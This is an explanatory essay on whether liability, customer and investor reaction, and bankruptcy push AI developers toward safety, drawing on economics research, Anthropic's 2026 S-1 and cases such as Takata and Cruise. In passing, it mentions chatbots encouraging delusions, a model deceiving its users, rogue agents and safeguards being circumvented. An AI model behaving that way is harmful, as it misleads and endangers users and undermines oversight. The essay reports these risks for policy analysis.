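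Lawsuits against medical device makers had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that sued companies introduced fewer new products, but the decline did not spread to other categories of device, and the companies patented as much as before. Litigation also appears to lead companies to develop safer devices. Because companies with bad devices are more likely to be sued, Galasso and Luo used two changes that affected the chance of a lawsuit: how much the public could learn about device injuries and how far federal law overrode state law. The main results remained.

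The clearest test of whether news of harm redirects engineering came from press coverage rather than a verdict. In late 2009, the media reported widely on accidents in which CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) used patents and regulatory clearances to compare diagnostic radiation devices with other devices before and after the news. Companies developed more technologies that reduced the radiation risk. The published version reports that they also brought out more new products, so the scare did not reduce innovation as the lawsuits over implants had.

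This is better evidence than a rise in total research spending, because it shows that companies worked on the danger that had hurt people. The speed of the response is also encouraging. Coverage of the accidents began in October 2009 and peaked in 2010, and Galasso and Luo treat 2010 as the first year of the response. Courts would have had little time to decide claims by then, so most of the early pressure probably came from worried patients and hospitals.

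However, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also began to take substantially longer to approve radiation devices than other devices, as Galasso and Luo show in an appendix, so manufacturers may have been trying to satisfy the regulator too. The study measures patents, so it shows that companies invented safer technology, but not how many patients it protected.

AI developers may find it harder to respond so directly. A scanner's radiation dose is a number that hospitals can ask about before buying and engineers can try to lower. There is no obvious equivalent number for a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, and a developer can announce improvements that its customers cannot easily check.

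### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that even if liability improves safety, it might add too little to justify the expense. A company whose product injures people will lose customers, and many products also have to meet safety regulations, so liability matters only as far as it adds to these pressures. Polinsky and Shavell cite studies of several widely sold products that support their view that it often adds little.

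Polinsky and Shavell consider two other possible benefits of liability and find both limited. Liability makes dangerous products more expensive, which should discourage people from buying them, but legal costs can raise the price too far. It also compensates victims, but many of them already have insurance. They weigh these benefits against legal expenses, which they estimate at more than a dollar for each dollar a victim receives. Rubin and Shepherd cite a similar figure for the whole tort system, in which costs and fees consume up to 54% of spending, or up to about $1.17 for each dollar that victims receive.

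Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this evidence comes nowhere near justifying such a large conclusion. They also reject the idea that only safety and insurance matter. In their view, a person wrongfully injured by a company is entitled to hold it to account, whether or not the lawsuit makes anyone else safer.

Goldberg and Zipursky are right that a few studies that fail to find an effect can't show that there is none, particularly when the comparison could not have detected a change in design. It is also hard to separate the effect of liability from that of the other two pressures, because customers can only punish a company for a danger they know about and, as Shapira argued, lawsuits produce some of the information that shapes reputations. But Polinsky and Shavell's point about cost still holds. Someone who wants to keep product liability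 for the sake of safety has to show that it prevents enough harm to justify the legal costs.

Polinsky and Shavell limited their argument to products for which market forces and regulation are strong. Chatbots are widely sold, but strong market forces also require buyers to know the risk. Someone who uses a chatbot every day soon learns whether it is good at writing emails, but will almost never personally encounter a danger that affects one user in a million. By the time there are enough cases for the public to notice, the company may have replaced the model. A hospital or bank that tests a system before buying it can learn more about its risks, at least for the failures it thinks to test.

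Regulation varies just as much. An AI system sold as a medical device may need FDA clearance, so Polinsky and Shavell's argument has some force there. A general-purpose chatbot needs no such clearance, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms, so liability would duplicate less of what regulation already does.

The argument also depends on the victims being customers, or at least people whose injuries customers care about. This may be true when a chatbot gives its own user dangerous medical advice, but not when a criminal uses a model to steal from a stranger. Shavell treats the two situations differently. He doubts the value of product liability where market forces are strong, but in his 2018 article he argues for extending strict liability to many more activities that endanger other people.

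## When customers and investors punish unsafe products

Polinsky and Shavell's argument depends partly on customers punishing companies for unsafe products. Economists have worked out when the fear of losing customers keeps a company careful, and studies of share prices roughly indicate how large the loss is in practice.

### What a company stands to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market without courts, where managers care only about money and buyers can't tell a good product from a bad one until they have used it. A company can sell a bad product at the price of a good one only once, because every buyer hears about it and none buys from the company again. It will keep its quality up only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

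Fierce competition can make quality worse. If competitors push the price down to the cost of making a good product, a company has no future profit to lose and will cheat on quality. Buyers have to pay somewhat more than that cost to give it a reason not to.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that he published in revised form in 1983, calculated how much more. He also allowed for features that buyers may not be able to judge even after purchase, and gave safety as an example. Let S be the one-time saving from cutting quality, π the yearly profit that depends on customers' trust, r the company's yearly discount rate and d the chance that customers find out. Steady profit of π a year is worth π/r today, so in simplified form the company keeps its quality up if

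d × π/r ≥ S

Suppose a developer earns $3 million a year in profit from its customers' trust and discounts future money at 15%. That profit is worth $20 million today. If skipping a precaution would save $10 million, the developer takes the precaution as long as customers would have at least a 50% chance of finding out that it hadn't. At 25%, it would expect to lose only $5 million by skipping the precaution, so it skips it. It would also skip the precaution if customers were certain to find out but only after six years, because the lost profit would then be worth about $8.6 million today.

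A growing company has more to lose. If the developer expected the $3 million a year to grow by 5% annually, that income would be worth $30 million, and a one-in-three chance of discovery would be enough to justify the precaution. This is good for AI safety, since much of what investors pay for in a leading AI company is profit it hasn't made yet. But a start-up that discounts the future at 30% would value a steady $3 million a year at only $10 million, so it would take the precaution only if discovery were certain. Klein and Leffler add that cheating is more profitable when new customers who haven't heard about past failures keep arriving, as they do in AI.

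Shapiro found that a minimum standard makes reputation more effective, so regulation can strengthen market pressure rather than replace it. If a rule forced the developer to spend $5 million of the $10 million, the developer could save only the other $5 million by cutting quality, and a 25% chance of discovery would be enough to stop it. But a standard also removes cheaper products that some customers would have preferred.

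### Measuring the loss from share prices

An event study estimates the effect of news from the abnormal change in a company's share price. Suppose a company worth $10 billion announces a recall, and its shares fall 3% on a day when we would have expected them to rise 1%, based on the rest of the market. The news has cost shareholders about 4% of the company's value, or $400 million. If the recall and the resulting lawsuits will cost $150 million, the other $250 million is the reputational penalty.

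The $150 million is uncertain because researchers rarely know how much investors expected the lawsuits to cost. If investors expected total costs of $400 million, there was no reputational penalty.

Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman applied this method to recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). Drug companies lost about 6% of their market value on average, far more than the direct cost of the recalls, and car makers also appeared to lose more than the repairs cost. However, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988 with corrected data and found little evidence of a significant loss. One possible reason is that car recalls are common and often end with a free repair, so investors may learn little from another one.

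Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) that airlines that had caused a crash lost about 2% of their stock market value, while airlines that hadn't caused one had no statistically significant loss. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the fall, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to lost trust.

This is encouraging, because an airline has more reason to train its pilots well when the penalty for a crash depends on fault. But a plane crash is easier to judge than most AI failures. Crashes are widely reported, and government investigators publish what they find. When a chatbot gives someone bad advice about a medicine, there is usually no investigation, and the user may never connect the advice with the illness that followed.

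### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Passengers have an obvious reason to avoid an airline whose planes crash, but customers of a factory that pollutes a river have much less reason to leave if they don't live near the river.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, tested whether polluters lose more than the law makes them pay. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured share returns over two days around the first press report of each, and had documented fines for 148 of them. The companies lost a significant amount of market value, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties, so damage to their reputations added little or nothing.

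*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced this result and repeated the study with newer cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases than in the earlier ones, and the average reputational penalty was still statistically insignificant.

Companies that deceive their investors fare very differently from polluters. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found that the reputational loss from false accounts was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. Investors, customers and suppliers all had reason to demand better terms from a company that had lied about its finances, whereas a polluter's customers had received what they paid for.

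The pattern fits the model, though these are averages and a few notorious polluters may have lost many customers. If customers don't care about a harm, the company has no profit at risk, however likely they are to find out. For harm to outsiders, then, most of the pressure has to come from the law, which may not apply it evenly. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the pollution study, could explain very little of why some polluters paid more than others.

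If a criminal used an AI model against strangers, some of the developer's customers would leave on principle or because they feared bad publicity, but the pollution studies suggest that not many would.

### When one company's accident hurts its rivals

In the basic model, buyers know which company made the bad product. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't tell companies apart, one company's poor quality reduces the whole industry's future sales. Suppose an accident would cost five developers $2 billion each, and one of them could prevent it with a $3 billion precaution. That developer would save itself only $2 billion, so it won't buy the precaution, even though the industry as a whole would be $7 billion better off.

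In 2007, US authorities announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, most of them because of lead. Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman found in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (2012) that sales of infant and preschool toys that Christmas were about 25% below average even for manufacturers that had recalled nothing. However, a manufacturer that recalled one type of toy did not lose a disproportionate share of its sales of other types. Parents seem to have avoided types of toy more than particular companies, which hurt some careful manufacturers and punished careless ones only lightly.

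Something similar happened after Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimate in *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023) that the scandal cost BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart about 105,000 sales in the United States, worth $7.7 billion. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to the other German brands, but more turned away from German cars. The scandal is also a partial exception to the pollution result, because the exhaust mostly harmed outsiders but Volkswagen had also deceived its customers about how clean their cars were.

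The buyers who became suspicious of other German brands were partly justified. In 2020, the parent company of Mercedes-Benz agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle US allegations that it had cheated on emissions too. When companies build their products in similar ways, a failure at one is evidence about the others. AI developers train their models by broadly similar methods, so if one company's model deceives its users, other companies' customers have some reason to worry. But a developer that has already found and fixed the problem may be punished unfairly if it can't prove that to its customers.

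Anthropic considers other developers' accidents a risk to its own business. Before it first sold shares to the public, it warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could do "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", even if its own models caused no harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Companies that share a reputation also have a reason to watch each other. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Mutual inspection would be harder in AI, where developers compete for the same customers and may not want a competitor's engineers looking at an unreleased model.

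### ChatGPT's growth during the lawsuits

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all by late September 2026. During those months, OpenAI faced a growing number of lawsuits over suicides and other harms blamed on ChatGPT. Customers may not have cared, but these user totals alone don't establish that.

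User growth alone can't show whether the lawsuits drove people away, because nobody knows how many users OpenAI would have had without them. If it would have reached 1.3 billion, then it had 100 million fewer users because of the bad publicity, even though it gained 400 million that year. AI models improved quickly over the same period, and many people were trying a chatbot for the first time. The total can also rise while OpenAI loses the people most worried about the allegations, such as parents, or loses businesses, which bring in far more revenue than free accounts.

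A better test would compare ChatGPT with similar chatbots in the weeks after a widely reported lawsuit. It would miss part of the effect if the news put people off chatbots in general, as happened with the toys. It would also need OpenAI's figures on who left and what they had been paying, which outside researchers mostly don't have.

The growth does rule out a mass departure. It also matters for timing, whatever happened to OpenAI's reputation. Market pressure is supposed to limit harm by keeping people away from a dangerous product, but OpenAI added about 400 million weekly users before the courts had decided whether its product was dangerous.

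### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe the risks to its business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, therefore shows how one leading developer thinks safety affects its business, or at least how its lawyers thought it should describe this. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, though Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS that long lists of risks are common.

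Anthropic told investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to more safety incidents and damage its reputation. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported that the company also conceded that people had already got around its safeguards. A few customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, provide much of Anthropic's revenue. Losing even one could hurt the company, so these customers have more influence than a person with a monthly subscription.

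However, their influence mainly protects the customers themselves. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic lists harms such as job losses and rogue agents only as risks to itself, not to everyone else. This is to be expected, since a prospectus exists to warn investors, but the pollution studies found the same gap. Harm to outsiders affects the share price only if someone can make the company pay for it.

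Caution can even damage a company's reputation. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Whether or not Anthropic was right to refuse, those customers would be reacting to a dispute with the government rather than to an unsafe product.

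Safety testing also costs money. Before each release, Anthropic checks whether the model could help cyberattackers, and it may delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use depending on its assessments. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks what would happen if a safety team wanted more testing after the company had promised customers a delivery date and reserved the computing capacity. He suggests that boards, before approving a launch, require their finance chiefs to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay. A competitor could win the waiting customers during that time.

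In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic plays down how much it would give up for safety. By his account, it will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get its AI to help build better AI. Damages don't correct this race problem, and the fear of losing customers can make it worse.

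Customers react quickly to faults they can see. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow by its standards. He attributes the slow growth partly to users' dislike of several of its models and to a strong competing model from OpenAI. Few safety problems are as easy for users to spot as the faults that make them dislike a model.

### Whether AI developers' share prices react

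Investors might notice risks that ordinary users miss, because they have money at stake and can pay analysts to look for them. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects incidents with rogue models to affect shareholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. If investors agreed, an event study could detect a fall in the developer's share price after such an incident.

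Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been publicly traded for many years. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies it as the owner of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic followed on November 19, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

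Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed the day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors had been able to read the 93 pages of risks for more than three weeks, so the offer price presumably already reflected those risks, and the rise doesn't show that investors ignored them. Investors may also have believed the warnings and still expected the profits to be worth the risk, particularly if most of the harm would fall on other people.

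No published event study seems to have measured how a leading AI developer's shares respond to safety incidents. In one well-known case, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023 after Reuters reported that an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope. But investors were worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, so the fall is better evidence of how they respond to competition than of how they respond to safety problems.

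A proper study would be difficult for now. Anthropic's shares had traded for only eleven days by December 4, while researchers usually need months of earlier prices to estimate how a share normally moves. The older companies earn most of their money from other products, and SpaceX also launches rockets, so their share prices reflect more than AI. An incident that cost a $2 trillion company $5 billion would lower its share price by 0.25%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes. OpenAI was still private when the parents in Raine v. OpenAI sued in August 2025, so it had no public share price to react. Prediction markets may offer a partial substitute. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that news of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue lowered the company's value by about 4% before it went public.

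Even if a safety incident lowered the share price, investors would have limited power to make Anthropic change. Its founders' company controls 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust intended to be independent can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic. This protects the company from shareholders who want it to cut corners as well as from those who want it to be more careful. Investors' main leverage is that Anthropic will probably need more of their money. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the offering and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

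## Bankruptcy and market exit

When customers and investors leave a company, its share price can fall, and if enough of them leave, the company closes. It seems natural to expect unsafe developers to close sooner than safe ones.

Market exit covers three different events. A company can fail, as the airbag maker Takata did in 2017. It can leave one line of business, as Uber did when it gave up developing self-driving cars. Or it can withdraw a product, as Snap did with the speed filter and as some chatbot companies have done with features that drew lawsuits. Withdrawal is usually the best of these for safety, because the people who understand the fault are still there to build something better, whereas they disperse when a company fails.

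### Which companies leave

In *Selection and the Evolution of Industry* (1982), the economist Boyan Jovanovic modelled an industry in which new companies don't know how efficient they are and learn a little more from each year's costs. Companies that turn out to be efficient grow, while the others shrink and eventually leave, so the industry becomes more efficient even if no single company does.

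The same process would make an industry safer if unsafe companies had higher costs, but their costs are often lower. In the earlier example of unpaid and late claims, a developer that skipped a $10 million precaution expected to pay only about $3.2 million more in damages. That left it about $6.8 million better off than a careful competitor, which would therefore close first in a price war.

In the late 1990s, Takata began selling an airbag inflator that used ammonium nitrate, a cheap explosive that can become unstable in heat and humidity. The New York Times reported in 2016 that scientists at Autoliv, a competitor, thought the compound was too dangerous, and that Autoliv lost business to Takata for years because it wouldn't match the price. Takata's design became the more expensive one only after its inflators had sprayed metal fragments at drivers and tens of millions of cars had been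 recalled.

### Uber, Cruise and Builder.ai

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its road tests, settled with members of her family within two weeks and resumed testing on a small scale that December. It didn't leave the field until December 2020, when it transferred its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

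The crash set the unit back but probably did not cause the exit. Thirteen months after Herzberg's death, Toyota and other investors invested $1 billion in it at a valuation of $7.25 billion. By late 2020, the unit was still losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the pandemic had cut Uber's income from rides. Much of the staff and technology then moved to Aurora, which now runs driverless trucks in Texas.

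Competitors had a chance to learn from the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reported in November 2019 that Uber's software could not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The board also criticised Uber's supervision of its safety drivers. That month an industry group that included Ford, GM and Toyota published guidance on training and overseeing test drivers. The family's settlement was confidential, so other developers could have learned very little from it.

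General Motors took less time to give up on its robotaxi company, Cruise. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the state's regulator accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

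The crash itself cost Cruise little compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company since 2016. The pedestrian reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million, and state and federal fines came to about $2 million. The suspension of Cruise's permit was far more expensive, because it took the cars off the road while Waymo, Google's sister company, kept expanding. But the permit requirement is ex ante regulation, and without it Cruise could have paid the pedestrian and kept its cars on the road.

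Cruise's recall notice explained the fault, and the company published an outside investigation, so Waymo's engineers could check whether their own cars had the same fault. GM moved some of Cruise's engineers to work on its driver-assistance systems and laid off about half of the unit's remaining staff.

Exit may still have removed the worse driving systems. Shortly after the Tempe crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between safety-driver interventions, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles in California. The two companies counted interventions differently, but the gap is very large. A robotaxi that drives badly is both dangerous and hard to sell, so commercial pressure favored safety.

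Bankruptcy and market exit won't always give AI developers timely safety feedback. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that developers have a good commercial reason to fix frequent failures that customers notice, such as invented facts. Work to prevent rare catastrophes gives them no reliable advantage over competitors, so a company that neglects it may be financially healthy until a catastrophe happens.

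Companies also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development and counted Microsoft among its investors, announced its insolvency in May 2025. It had overstated its sales, and a lender had seized most of its cash. A count of failed AI companies is therefore a poor measure of whether the market punishes danger, because it includes failures like this one, which teach other start-ups nothing about preventing injuries.

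### What happens to the victims' claims

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, the law automatically pauses most lawsuits against it, and the court deals with the claims together. If the company has injured thousands of people, a trust usually takes over the injury claims and pays them according to a schedule. This spares victims separate trials, but they compete for a limited sum.

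Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 with about 16,500 suits pending. It was still solvent and profitable, and no Fortune 500 company had used bankruptcy to handle injury claims before. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so the company expected far more claims from people who were not yet ill.

Its trust paid claims in full at first but ran short of money within about two years. After a reorganisation in 1995 it paid 10% of a claim's agreed value, and in 2001 it cut this to 5%. A worker whose claim the trust valued at $100,000 would have received the full amount in 1989 but $5,000 in 2002, for the same disease caused by the same product.

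In *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (1988), Craig Calhoun and Henryk Hiller reject the charge that Johns-Manville's bankruptcy was a travesty of justice. They argue that a large company can postpone and sometimes escape liability, but is also the only party likely to have money when a slow disease appears. Their argument has merit, because Johns-Manville gave up asbestos, stayed in business and helped to fund the trust, whereas a liquidation in 1982 might have left nothing for people who fell ill in the 1990s.

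Takata's bankruptcy took its dangerous airbag inflators off the market more cleanly. The company agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to fraud over its test data and filed for bankruptcy that June. A competitor, Key Safety Systems, bought most of the business for about $1.6 billion but refused to take the ammonium nitrate inflators. But millions of them were already in cars, and they kept killing people for years. The criminal settlement set aside $850 million for carmakers and $125 million for injured people, including some injured after the settlement.

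An AI developer could leave similar claims behind if, for example, its coding model had put the same hidden flaw into thousands of companies' software. The businesses attacked first would sue while the developer still had money. Those attacked after its bankruptcy would share whatever remained with its suppliers and unsecured lenders, after lenders with collateral had been paid.

### When the harm exceeds what the company has

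Bankruptcy can leave victims uncompensated, and a company that expects to go bankrupt after a disaster also has less reason to prevent it. John Summers described this weaker incentive in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), and Shavell analysed what happens when an injurer's assets are smaller than the harm it might do in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

In the standard model, a strictly liable company minimises x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company can't lose more than it has, so if W is its wealth and W is less than H, it minimises

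x + p(x)W

Bankruptcy limits a company's losses to what it is worth, so a company worth $1 trillion that risks a $5 trillion harm faces at most a fifth of the cost. Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of that harm by one percentage point. It prevents $50 billion of expected harm but saves the company only $10 billion, so the company will reject it if it costs $20 billion. Punitive damages can't correct this, because the company already can't pay for the harm itself.

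Developers that could go bankrupt have even less incentive to take precautions that would make a disaster smaller. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release.

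He argues that a negligence rule does better because a careful developer may avoid liability altogether and keep its assets. In a second example, a developer with $5 billion risks causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the option of doing nothing and shows the totals under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm, for society | Cost plus expected loss, for the developer |
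|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the developer chooses the basic one. The developer would adopt the advanced programme if a court would excuse any developer that had done so, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than $60 million.

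Ramakrishnan's own numbers don't support his view that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, at least if the developer cares only about money. Even with no precautions, its expected loss is only $100 million, so it won't spend $200 million to avoid liability under any rule. The programme would become worthwhile only if the developer had about $30 billion at stake. Negligence does improve incentives when a company's assets fall somewhat short of the harm, but it can't do much when the shortfall is very large.

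Some economists have argued that having few assets can make a company more careful. T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so precautions effectively cost it less than their price. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) replies that a company acting in its shareholders' interest would pay out its spare cash as dividends before any accident, so a dollar spent on safety would cost shareholders a full dollar. Beard's effect is also tiny for rare disasters, since a 1% chance of bankruptcy reduces the effective cost of safety spending by only about 1%.

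Trout's more serious objection is that the model leaves out much of what the people running a company care about, such as its future profits and things other than money. Leaving out future profits matters less if W is the company's market value, which already includes expected profits. But shareholders could have $1 trillion to lose while victims of a catastrophe could collect much less, because the catastrophe could wipe out most of the company's value.

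### Evidence from hazardous industries

If companies can limit their losses through bankruptcy, we would expect some to move dangerous work into businesses with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in the United States between 1967 and 1980, when liability for workers' illnesses rose sharply. As van 't Veld and colleagues describe the result, small companies entered an industry faster where more workers were exposed to carcinogens. Ringleb and Wiggins suggest that large companies had shed the most dangerous stages of production. Long delays between exposure and disease made this especially attractive, because a small company could close before anyone fell ill.

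The result has other possible explanations. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton, 1998) shows that higher liability can make a smaller scale of production more efficient, which lets new companies enter the market even if every company can pay its debts. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) found that strict liability for polluters made toxic releases less frequent and less severe. Small companies may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

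Evidence from oil shipping is mixed. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that when Congress was about to lift the limits on liability for spills in 1990, shipowners prepared to split their fleets into single-ship companies, and one Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage for at least 10 cents a barrel. The share of tankers in US trade that belonged to single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991, although much of that rise could have come before the new law. But Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill raised their liability. A contractor with no assets at risk is also careless, and the company that hired it may end up paying for its accidents.

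The best evidence on parent companies comes from a 1998 Supreme Court decision, United States v. Bestfoods. Some federal appeals courts had made parents pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's site if they had enough control over the subsidiary. The Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had run the polluting facility themselves. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in regions where the decision gave parents new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. Their sample had 6,953 parents, and they could compare plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals.

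Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the others. Production and employment did not noticeably change, but the plants made 15% to 17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to prevent pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closest to insolvency, where a parent's protection matters most. This is convincing evidence that companies take less care when someone else will pay, though an increase of only 5% to 9% also suggests that other pressures kept most of the pollution under control.

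In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to buy cover, usually a bond, for environmental damage that they might not be able to pay for. Violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small producers but not among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Many small producers cut production, and those with the worst records left the market. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

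Market exit would work this way if it selected on safety. The bond made a poor record expensive before the next spill, so the dangerous producers were the ones that became unprofitable. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, points out that requirements like this can also shut out companies just because they are poor.

But the bonds have not solved the problem of abandoned wells. Texas has a record backlog of more than 11,000 unplugged wells whose operators have gone out of business, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Large companies often sell ageing wells to small, poorly funded ones, and a recently transferred well is 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged. Plugging a well typically costs between $22,000 and $180,000, and the guarantees that states require are often too small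 to make plugging worthwhile, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

### Rich developers, start-ups and downloadable models

Google releases its own AI models, so a victim who wins in court can collect from one of the richest companies in the world. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He also concluded that many start-ups could not.

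In mid-2025 he thought such a judgment might bankrupt Anthropic. That is out of date, since by Mowshowitz's estimate Anthropic has enough cash to pay it several times over. But if Anthropic did go bankrupt, the suppliers it has promised to buy computing power from could claim against the same assets as the people it had injured.

Wealth therefore largely solves the problem for a $20 billion accident but does little to solve it for a $5 trillion one. For accidents between those sizes, a rich developer can pay much more of the damages than a poor one. Trout thinks the race for market share distorts the leading developers' decisions more than the limit on what they can lose does. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That seems right for the leaders, but the argument is weaker for a company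 with 20 employees.

Victims also have a much harder time recovering money from a rich investor than from a rich developer. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, so Microsoft isn't liable for OpenAI's debts just because it owns part of the company. A plaintiff has to show that Microsoft itself did something wrong. According to Ramakrishnan, one complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o through a joint safety board even though it knew that OpenAI had cut testing short. If courts accept this kind of argument, investors may review models more carefully, or they may decide that it is safer not to review them at all.

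Companies can also try to separate their money from their liabilities after the harm is done. In 2021, Johnson & Johnson moved tens of thousands of claims over its talc powder into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. Courts rejected this and two later attempts, the last in 2025, but the first filing alone delayed most of the lawsuits for well over a year. An AI developer could try the same approach, although those rulings make it less likely to succeed.

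For start-ups, the wells are a closer comparison. Instead of offering a risky service itself, such as an AI therapist, a large developer could sell access to its model to a start-up that does. The start-up has few assets to lose and may not exist by the time a victim sues. Victims can try to sue the large developer instead, and Brooks's result suggests that some developers would rather keep a dangerous use under their own control than leave it to a careless partner.

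Freely downloadable models weaken all three kinds of exit. The developer can take a model off its website, but it can't recall the copies people have already saved. If the developer leaves the business or goes bankrupt, the model keeps working, with nobody responsible for fixing it. Its users may not pay, so the developer may have little revenue to lose when they leave. A large company that publishes such a model still has assets that a court can reach, but a small laboratory may not. Collecting a US judgment from a developer in another country can be difficult even if the developer is rich.

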